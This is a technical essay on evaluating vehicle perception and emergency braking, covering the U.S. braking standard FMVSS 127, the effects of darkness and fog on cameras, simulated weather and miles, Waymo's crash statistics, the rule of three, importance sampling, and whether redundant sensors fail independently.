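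The number of runs limits what the trial shows about each car. Kidd and Spivey ended a series after two consecutive near-complete stops, so the Subaru had only two runs in nearly all of its 26 conditions, and 53 in total. Two clean runs are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 22 per cent. Pooling all 53 runs raises the lower limit to about 91 per cent, but this assumes that every condition was equally hard. The failures with strips are more certain. They cover six combinations of lighting and direction, and if each had at least two runs, a system that responded more than 22 per cent of the time would very probably have responded at least once. Results from three models are also weak evidence about the market as a whole.

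AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports similar results from trials by the motoring association AAA. Cars avoided the pedestrian at night in 60 per cent of cases in 2025, up from none in 2019. The effects of the clothing that American roadside assistance workers wear ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Kidd and Spivey did not test safety vests, which have reflective strips on bright fluorescent material and may keep the outline of the body intact. In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025), Kidd argues that governments should keep advising people to wear reflective clothing at night. The advice still makes sense because most cars have a human driver watching the road.

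### The American braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. The car must brake automatically when a collision is imminent with a vehicle ahead at 10 to 145 km/h, or with a pedestrian at 10 to 73 km/h. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, it must not touch the target. The lighting trade publication Driving Vision News reports that the night pedestrian tests take place without street lighting, on both low and high beam, and include crossing pedestrians. The standard also includes two tests for false braking, and requires the car to warn the driver when a blocked sensor or another malfunction reduces performance below the required level.

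Carmakers asked for a pass mark such as five successes in seven runs, and NHTSA refused. A car that hits the target three times in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of passing under that rule. Requiring every run to succeed is much stricter. Assuming a test programme of 20 conditions with one run each, a car with a 95 per cent pass rate in each condition would pass all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need a pass rate of 99.7 per cent in each condition, so small variations between runs matter a lot to manufacturers.

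NHTSA's November 2024 notice of the same title, which answers the carmakers' petitions, describes the dispute over those variations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their trade association, pointed to NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car travels 1.7 metres in that time. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² and would otherwise have only just stopped short of the target hits it at about 17 km/h if it brakes 0.15 seconds later. The carmakers also wanted the standard to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which would cover a delay of only about 0.05 seconds. NHTSA replied that manufacturers may choose when their cars brake, so they can build in a margin.

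Braking earlier, on weaker evidence, causes more false alarms. Land Line's *NHTSA* mentions an investigation into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with nothing in the road, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. Two false-braking tests can cover only a few of the shadows, bridges and guardrails that might cause such braking.

NHTSA argued in 2024 that carmakers could meet the standard in time. In IIHS tests at 70 km/h with a stationary car as the target, the share of vehicles that avoided it in every run had risen from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. In NHTSA's research, one vehicle had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario. The Alliance objected that even this vehicle failed at least one run of the most demanding test.

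On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, which is open for public comment, so in December 2026 the 2029 deadline still stands. The agency cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

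The Alliance has also challenged the standard in court. The case began in January 2025, and the court paused it the following month while the government reviewed the rule, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report on Boursorama, lists the case as still pending in November 2026. The carmakers consider the requirement to stop from 100 km/h without contact unrealistic.

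### Tuning to a public test

A legal standard has to give the same result whoever runs the test, so NHTSA specifies the mannequin, the speeds and the track conditions in detail. Developers can then add pictures of that mannequin to their training data and adjust their thresholds until the car reliably brakes for it. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a team with a deadline for passing the test will naturally work on the cases that decide the result. The score is then a less reliable measure of how the car reacts to real people.

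The carmakers' own argument illustrates how much a test can shape the product. The Alliance told NHTSA that the agency's 2023 results were not a fair basis for the new rule because manufacturers had designed those cars only to meet a voluntary commitment from 2016. That commitment covered only low speeds, and NHTSA notes that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur above its range, at more than 40 km/h. Kidd and Spivey similarly warn that standard mannequins may lead developers to design algorithms too narrowly, and recommend that testing organisations vary the mannequins' clothing.

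Euro NCAP, the consumer rating programme for cars sold in Europe, adds variations around the standard scenarios in its 2026 protocols. These "robustness layers" are meant to find systems that work only at the exact test settings. Developers can tune to published variations too, but a detector that handles a range of conditions is more likely to work on the street. A tester can go further by publishing the range and keeping the exact values secret until the day of the test. Regulators have less freedom to do this because manufacturers must be able to check in advance that their cars comply. Consumer ratings in the United States are further behind, as NHTSA (2025) postponed adding pedestrian braking to its rating programme by a year, to model year 2027.

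### What darkness and weather do to an image

In darkness, a camera collects less light, so random variation in each pixel is larger relative to the signal. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons during an exposure varies by about 1 per cent, and one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent. A coat 10 per cent darker than the road stands out by day, but at night the difference is no larger than the noise in a single pixel. Headlamps help less at longer distances because a pedestrian twice as far away receives a quarter of the light and low beams point downwards.

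A longer exposure collects more light but blurs movement. During an assumed exposure of 1/30 second, a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s moves almost 5 cm. At 21 metres, this blurs her outline across 4 pixels in the image from the camera described earlier, in which her legs are only about 10 pixels wide.

Glare from low sun or oncoming headlamps saturates some pixels, and detail there is lost. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and on a dirty windscreen, which spreads a pale veil over the rest of the image. If the veil is as bright as the scene, it halves the contrast there.

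In fog, droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it, so distant objects fade into grey. The contrast that remains at distance d is approximately

C = C₀ · e^(−3d/V)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and V is the visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast. Light from the car's own headlamps has to pass through the fog twice. For a visibility of 100 metres:

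| Distance | Why it matters | Contrast left by day | Headlamp light left, compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | Stopping from 50 km/h | 53% | 28% |
| 50 m | | 22% | 5% |
| 82 m | Stopping from 110 km/h, dry road | 9% | 0.7% |

Suppose that a detector needs a contrast of 20 per cent. In fog, it can detect a person in black against a pale background at up to about 54 metres. In the same fog, it can detect a person in a light grey coat, whose contrast is 30 per cent in clear air, only up to about 14 metres. With the dry-road braking figures, the safe speed falls from 87 to 38 km/h. A fog trial with one dark mannequin would therefore overestimate the detection range for people in paler clothing, even if the tester measured the fog precisely.

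Rain degrades the image mostly through drops on the windscreen or lens cover. A drop 3 mm wide on glass 5 cm in front of the camera can blur a patch about 110 pixels across, more than twice as wide as an adult appears at 21 metres, until the wiper removes it. Wet roads also reflect lamps and signs, and spray from a lorry acts like a small patch of dense fog. Dust resembles fog but is less even, and farm and mining machines often raise it in their own path. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in every frame, so an object that moves behind it can stay hidden for a long time. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla's driver-assistance software performs in glare, fog and dust.

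### Digitally added weather

Most developers cannot wait for every kind of weather, so they often alter clear images instead. To add fog, software estimates the distance of every pixel, reduces its brightness with the formula above, and mixes in the fog's grey. Such tests are cheap and repeatable. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found that standard detectors kept 30 to 60 per cent of their original performance on images with added noise, blur and weather.

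Artificial weather leaves out much of what accompanies real weather. An altered photograph of a sunny street still has dry tarmac, sharp shadows and pedestrians without hoods or umbrellas. Unless the developers add them, it also lacks drops on the lens and the glow of the car's headlamps in the fog. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 image classifiers and found that those that coped better with artificial changes were often little or no better with natural ones. They studied general photographs rather than driving scenes, so they did not measure performance in fog on a road, but their result is a reason not to accept a good score on altered images as proof of how a system will perform in real weather.

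A poor score on altered images is still useful, because a detector that fails in simulated fog probably has trouble in real fog too. Before relying on a good score, a developer needs to test the same detector in real conditions and compare the results. In the stop-sign example, engineers could drive towards real signs in fog of measured visibility, for instance in a fog tunnel, and check whether detection fails at the distance corresponding to the haze setting of 0.5. If the results disagree, the developer can correct the simulation or stop using it for that condition.

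### Deliberate interference

People can also deliberately alter what a camera records, and commercial systems have proved vulnerable to some extent. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance camera, treated images projected for a fraction of a second as real objects. Both systems are now several generations old. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that some altered signs from earlier academic work succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular commercial system, but the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so a brief failure does not erase it. The same memory could also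 preserve a false sign. An assessor should therefore test the complete system on a vehicle, because testing the detector alone can overstate the risk of missed signs and overlook the risk of false signs persisting.

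## How much driving and flying, real or simulated, counts as evidence

Unlike track trials, daily use exposes vehicles to thousands of situations that nobody planned. But serious accidents are so rare that a fleet has to travel a very long way before having none is much evidence that it is safe. Simulation adds distance cheaply, but simulated miles are evidence only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real world.

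### The rule of three

Suppose that a vehicle has the same small chance λ of a fatal crash on every mile. The probability that it travels n miles without one is then e^(−λn). As with repeated track runs, the highest rate that remains possible with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Since −ln 0.05 is 2.996, that rate is about

λ = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

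The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 U.S. traffic death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to travel 3 / (1.10 × 10⁻⁸), or about 273 million miles, without a death. The newest estimate, in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), is 1.02 for January to June 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because death rates are usually lower in the first half of the year.

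Showing that a vehicle meets the indicative European value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle running day and night.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, did this calculation with the 2013 death rate of 1.09 and got almost the same distance. They also asked two harder questions. The last column assumes 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph:

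| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human one, and nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

The second row follows from the number of deaths needed. An estimate within 20 per cent takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the third row the formula is

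n = λ₁ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the vehicle's true rate. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 per cent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The distance grows quickly as the two rates approach each other, and an improvement of only 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

Proving a large improvement takes far less driving, but the formula is unreliable in this case because it assumes a fair number of deaths. An exact calculation shows that a fleet with a death rate 80 per cent below the 2025 human rate needs about 570 million miles for an 87 per cent chance of proving that it is safer. It can have up to two deaths over that distance and still prove this.

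Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone before selling a vehicle. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. The American death rate per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.19 in 2024.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a regular comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million miles that the cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates are crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

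| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93 per cent rarer than the benchmark, and those with cyclists 86 per cent rarer.

Waymo did the analysis itself, using the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must file with NHTSA. It publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the work, and its method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

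How much safer Waymo appears than human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. The human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90 per cent below the local benchmark but would be only 66 per cent below the Phoenix one. Waymo also raises its injury benchmarks to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that police never learn of. Without that correction, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the correction explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

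The best outside check on Waymo's own figures is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers took the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes. They judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22 per cent of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

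The agreement is weaker for individual cities. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is far below Waymo's 90 per cent, though IIHS counted all reportable crashes over an earlier period and Waymo's figure covers only injuries.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports objections from outside the company that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison may therefore mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that summary figures can serve as publicity and give too little weight to unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

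Insurance claims data address part of the first objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 25.3-million-mile study that Waymo carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent car models with modern driver assistance. The human drivers in that comparison included tired and drunk ones, and Waymo says it cannot build a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The comparison therefore does not yet show how Waymo's cars measure up to the "competent and careful" driver in the draft global rules.

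Nearly half of the miles that Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate without better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that deploy them have fallen by the same 82 per cent. That is a good answer for injuries in general, but there is no such second measure for serious injuries.

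Waymo's cars improved least on the benchmark in rear-end crashes, with 88 that caused an injury compared with 169 in the benchmark. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The category does not separate cars that hit the vehicle ahead from cars that braked and were hit from behind, so it is unclear how many of these crashes began with a false alarm. A low overall crash rate also does not rule out particular defects, and Waymo has recalled its software several times to correct some.

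### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars over 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate.

At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data*, a 2026 report on Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Counting one death changes the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and raises the bound to 1.75 per 100 million miles. A tester who left this crash out because the Waymo car was hit from behind would also have to remove from the human benchmark the deaths in which the driver did nothing wrong.

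The national death rate is also a somewhat too strict benchmark for a fleet, because it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles, while a company counts the crashes that its own vehicles are in. A crash between two cars that kills one person adds one death to the national total but appears in the records of both cars. According to Waymo, the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The mismatch is smaller for deaths, because many fatal crashes involve only one vehicle.

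The figures for serious injuries are more informative. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the reduction is at least 85 per cent after allowing for chance in so small a number. This makes a large reduction in deaths plausible but does not measure it, since a system could avoid most injuries and still fail in the few situations that cause deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* gives a pace of 50 million miles a quarter for the spring of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would reach 570 million miles in about a year and a half.

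### When earlier miles count for less

The rule of three assumes that the chance of a crash is the same on every mile. New software breaks this assumption, because an update can remove one kind of failure and introduce another. Waymo pools all its software versions, as studies of emergency braking commonly do, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. It uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is safe enough before release.

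Suppose that a company drives 50 million miles a quarter and changes its software every month (an assumption). Each version then has about 17 million miles. Without a death, those miles alone allow a rate of up to 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. The company can claim more only if it gives the earlier miles some weight w:

upper bound = 3 / (new miles + w × old miles)

With 250 million old miles, no deaths and a weight of 0.5, the bound is 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles. The weight has to come from an engineering argument. A weight near 1 might be reasonable for the detector's record after a change of map format, but a retrained detector might justify only a very low weight, at least until it has been tested on the old encounters in simulation.

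Roads and the people on them differ between cities, as the gap between the Phoenix and San Francisco benchmarks suggests. Waymo runs in 15 American cities, according to Clubic, but Waymo's analysis covers five areas. Road type matters at least as much. The comparison includes only surface streets, so it could not have revealed the difficulty with freeway construction sites that led Waymo to pause its freeway service in May 2026.

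Season affects both a vehicle's safety and the benchmark it is compared with. In NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities*, the national rate for 2016 rises from 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter to 1.27 in the last. A company that compared its winter driving with an annual average would look safer or more dangerous than it was. None of the cities in Waymo's analysis gets much snow, so its 271 million miles provide no evidence about driving in snow.

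### Three ways to simulate

Miles driven before a software change are weaker evidence about the new version, and developers simulate driving partly to make up for this. The simplest way is to run the new software on old recordings. The images are real but, as in the image tests described earlier, they stay the same whatever the software does.

Engineers can reconstruct a recorded event as a simulation in which the vehicle is free to depart from its recorded path. Waymo did this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many deaths. However, the sample contains only crashes that humans had, so it cannot show whether the software would cause new kinds of crash.

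A simulator can also render the camera images from a three-dimensional model of streets, people and light. The images then change in response to the vehicle's actions, and a tester can place a child behind any parked van. The weakness is that rendered images differ from real ones. A detector may fail on a synthetic pedestrian because her coat looks like plastic, or succeed because synthetic pedestrians have cleaner outlines than real ones.

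Simulations with abstract error models leave out the images and give the planner a list of objects with errors added, such as a missing car, a wrong distance or a late label. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a framework of this kind that does not depend on which component causes the error. The earlier motorway simulations, in which the vehicle ahead briefly vanished, used the same idea. Such simulations run very fast, but their results are only as accurate as the error model.

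In the earlier example of a stopped vehicle, 14 missed frames in a row led to a crash. A model that treats misses as independent would almost never produce such a run. But a detector that misses 5 per cent of frames may have only a 10 per cent chance per frame of finding an object again after losing it. Gaps then last ten frames on average, and one in four lasts at least 14. Engineers therefore have to fit the gap lengths to recordings, as well as the overall miss rate.

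### Making rare events common

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent than they are in traffic and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulation, the estimated collision rate is

P ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs and I is 1 if run i ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

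Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one approach out of 10,000, and that the car hits her in 2 per cent of those cases. The true rate is two collisions in a million approaches, so an ordinary simulation needs about five million runs to produce ten. If the simulator makes the pedestrian step out in half the runs, 1,000 runs produce about ten collisions. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 10 × 0.0002 / 1,000, again two in a million. The method needs 5,000 times fewer runs for the same precision. (All the inputs are assumptions.)

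The weights depend on knowing how often people step out in real traffic. If they do so three times as often as assumed, the estimate is a third of the true rate, and adding runs will not correct it. Dangers the tester did not foresee are a bigger problem. Suppose the car also hits something in one in 100,000 ordinary approaches, perhaps because of a reflection. The true rate is then six times the estimate, but the 500 ordinary runs have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including such a collision. If one does occur, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate a thousandfold. The tester should treat that collision as a discovery and not delete it as an outlier, because it is the only sign of the unforeseen danger.

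In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They removed uneventful stretches of driving from the training so that the network learned only from safety-critical moments. They tested a real car among virtual vehicles on test tracks and reported that the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the result.

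The same research group has since applied its approach to Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They also found previously unknown situations that were dangerous for the system.

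This result is useful for Autoware but is a weak test of the claimed speed-up. Feng and Liu worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check. A system that crashes every 330 miles also doesn't need accelerated testing, because ordinary simulation would produce ten crashes in about 3,300 miles. That makes it easy to run both methods and check whether they agree. But agreement would be weak evidence that the accelerated method works for a car that crashes once in a million miles, because its rare collisions may come from situations that the trained drivers never create. Agreement also wouldn't test the traffic model that both methods share.

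One way to keep simulated situations realistic is to base them on real crashes, as *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) does. Crash records show how people come to crash, but they contain few crashes caused by a perception system.

### Obstacle courses for drones

Since 2024, the International Workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing has run a software-testing competition in which programs design obstacle courses to make a simulated drone fail. The drone flies a set route using PX4, an open-source autopilot, and obstacle-avoidance software. Each program places a few large boxes along the route, then uses the results of each flight to move them and make the next flight harder. It scores points when the drone hits a box or passes too close, as long as a safe way through exists.

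The competing programs found courses with only a few boxes where the drone hit a box or came dangerously close to one. Organisers repeat the flights because small differences in timing can make the drone crash on a course once and fly it cleanly the next time. A tester who flies each course only once may therefore miss a failure.

These courses show that the software can fail, and developers can study each flight to find out why. They do not give a failure rate, because the programs search for bad arrangements and nobody knows how often those occur where drones fly. The boxes are also large and solid, so a drone that avoids all of them might still fly into a wire.

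### Measuring the gap between simulated and real data

The quickest check compares the images as a whole. Testers feed real and synthetic images to a neural network and record the numbers in one of its inner layers. The Fréchet distance compares the averages μ and the spreads Σ of the two sets:

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If a single number has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in real images, and an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in synthetic ones, d² is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10. A small distance shows that the images are similar on average, but gives little information about the few unusual ones that a detector fails on.

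A better check is to rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator, run the detector on both versions and compare the results object by object. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 real pedestrians and 38 of their synthetic copies. The miss rates are nearly equal, but if only eight pedestrians are missed in both versions, the simulator makes the wrong pedestrians hard to see, and a developer who improves the detector on the synthetic misses may do little to reduce the real ones.

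The same comparison works for whole vehicles. Testers drive a situation on the track, repeat it in simulation, and compare when the vehicle brakes and where it stops. The results limit how much the simulation can prove, because

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation passes)

If 300 paired tests contain no case in which the simulated vehicle passed and the real one failed, the rate of such cases may still be as high as 1 per cent by the rule of three. A billion simulated runs without a failure would not lower that limit. Lowering it to one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 pairs with no such case. With fewer pairs, developers can claim a lower rate only for the parts of the simulation that they can justify in another way. This is easier for braking on dry asphalt, where the physics is well understood, than for the appearance of a wet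 coat under a street lamp.

### Exposure data for cars, drones and ground robots

Crash and mileage data are far better for cars than for drones or ground robots. Governments publish deaths and miles driven, police record crashes, and American operators of automated vehicles must report their crashes. These operators do not have to report mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo does so voluntarily. For the other companies, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports. It shows which types make up a larger or smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, but not whether automated cars crash less overall.

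Drone and robot records lack the same denominator. American rules for small commercial drones require operators to report accidents with a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other property, but not their hours in the air. Employers record injuries at work, but there is no comparable public count of the hours that ground robots run. An assessor usually has to rely on the operator's own logs. The table shows what different fleets could claim if nobody came to harm. Apart from Waymo's mileage, all the inputs are assumptions:

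| Fleet | Hours | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars, 271.3 million miles at 15 mph | 18 million | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 warehouse carriers, 16 hours a day for 300 days | 4.8 million | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000 drones, 2 hours a day for a year | 730,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Hours alone can mislead, because a drone over an empty field or a carrier in an empty aisle logs hours without meeting anyone. For a miss rate per encounter, the assessor has to count encounters. Showing a miss rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters. If each carrier in the table finds a person in its way once an hour, the fleet reaches that number in 19 working days. If each drone meets a person or an obstacle in its path once every 50 hours, the drone fleet needs more than 20 years.

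Encounters are useful evidence only if the operator notices the missed detections. If a carrier fails to detect a worker who happens to step aside, there will be no accident report. The operator can find such cases by going back through the recordings and comparing the camera's detections with those of another sensor, such as lidar.

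## Extra sensors and simple back-up detectors

A second sensor can reveal, after a drive, which obstacles the camera missed. It can also prevent a collision during the drive if it detects an obstacle the camera misses and the software responds to that detection.

### What each sensor measures

A camera depends on light from the sun, street lamps or headlamps. Lidar, radar and ultrasound send out their own signals and time the echo, so they work in darkness and measure distance directly.

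| Sensor | What it measures | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour | Darkness, glare, fog, dirt on the lens, objects that match their background |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from laser pulses | Fog, snow, dust and smoke; glass, mirrors and very dark surfaces |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, from radio waves | Objects close together; misleading echoes from metal plates and bridges |
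| Ultrasound | Distance, from sound pulses | Anything beyond a few metres; soft clothing, smooth surfaces at an angle, wind |

Radar is weakest at measuring direction. A radar with an assumed wavelength of 4 mm and an assumed antenna width of 10 cm can separate two objects only if they are at least about 2 degrees apart, or 3 metres at a distance of 82 metres. At that range it may not distinguish a stopped car in the lane from one on the hard shoulder. Ultrasound's range is too short for a car at 50 km/h, which needs 21 metres to stop, but a warehouse carrier that stops within 2 metres can use it at full speed.

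*3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey, recommends combining cameras, which recognise objects by colour and texture, with lidar, which measures distance accurately. Both work less well in fog. A lidar with a range of 100 metres in clear air reaches about 35 metres in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, once the spreading of the returning light is taken into account. In the same fog, the camera in the earlier example detected a person in black at up to 54 metres, but a person in light grey at only 14. *Perception Simplex* gives a rule of thumb under which dense fog cuts lidar's range from 100 metres to one. That is too pessimistic, because the rule ignores the spreading of the light, which limits the range even in clear air. Radar works almost as well in fog as in clear air.

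### Independent and shared misses

The chance that two channels, A and B, both miss an obstacle is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Suppose two channels, A and B, each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle in one case in 1,000,000. If B instead misses 5 per cent of the obstacles that A misses, both miss one in 20,000, which is 50 times as many.

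| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

The tolerable miss rate worked out earlier, one in 100,000, therefore allows the channels to share only 1 per cent of their misses.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far the errors of neural networks coincide, using small pictures of handwritten characters and everyday objects. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting values had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two networks make errors equally rarely, they share about 60 per cent of them, as in the last row of the table. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of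 a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still not independent. The results show that separately trained networks should not be treated as independent without evidence. Because they come from toy images, a developer still has to measure the correlation for a real camera and radar on the road.

Two channels need much less testing if their misses are independent. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, each then needs only about 1,170 encounters without a miss to support a joint rate of one miss in 100,000, whereas testing the pair together takes 300,000. But the developer must also show that the channels are independent enough. By the rule of three, showing that channel B misses at most 1 per cent of the encounters that channel A misses takes 300 misses by A, none shared by B. If A misses one encounter in 1,000, collecting those takes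 about 300,000 encounters, as many as testing the pair together. Tests in difficult conditions produce misses faster, but their results apply only to those conditions.

Some causes of failure affect different sensors almost independently. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. Software and calibration faults are less independent. A frozen or delayed frame corrupts the data before the software combines the sensors. If the software has the wrong angle between two sensors, it places the same object in two different positions, even though each sensor appears healthy. A half-degree error shifts an object 82 metres away by 0.7 metres, which can make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be on the kerb.

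An accurate second sensor helps only if the software uses its readings. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated crash of Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Camera and radar both located the car ahead accurately, but the camera software's confidence in its detection was 49.9 per cent, and Openpilot ignored any vehicle ahead when that figure was below 50 per cent. It therefore discarded the radar reading as well and hit the car. In another crash, the camera overestimated the distance to the car ahead, and the software matched that estimate to the radar echo of a vehicle in the next lane.

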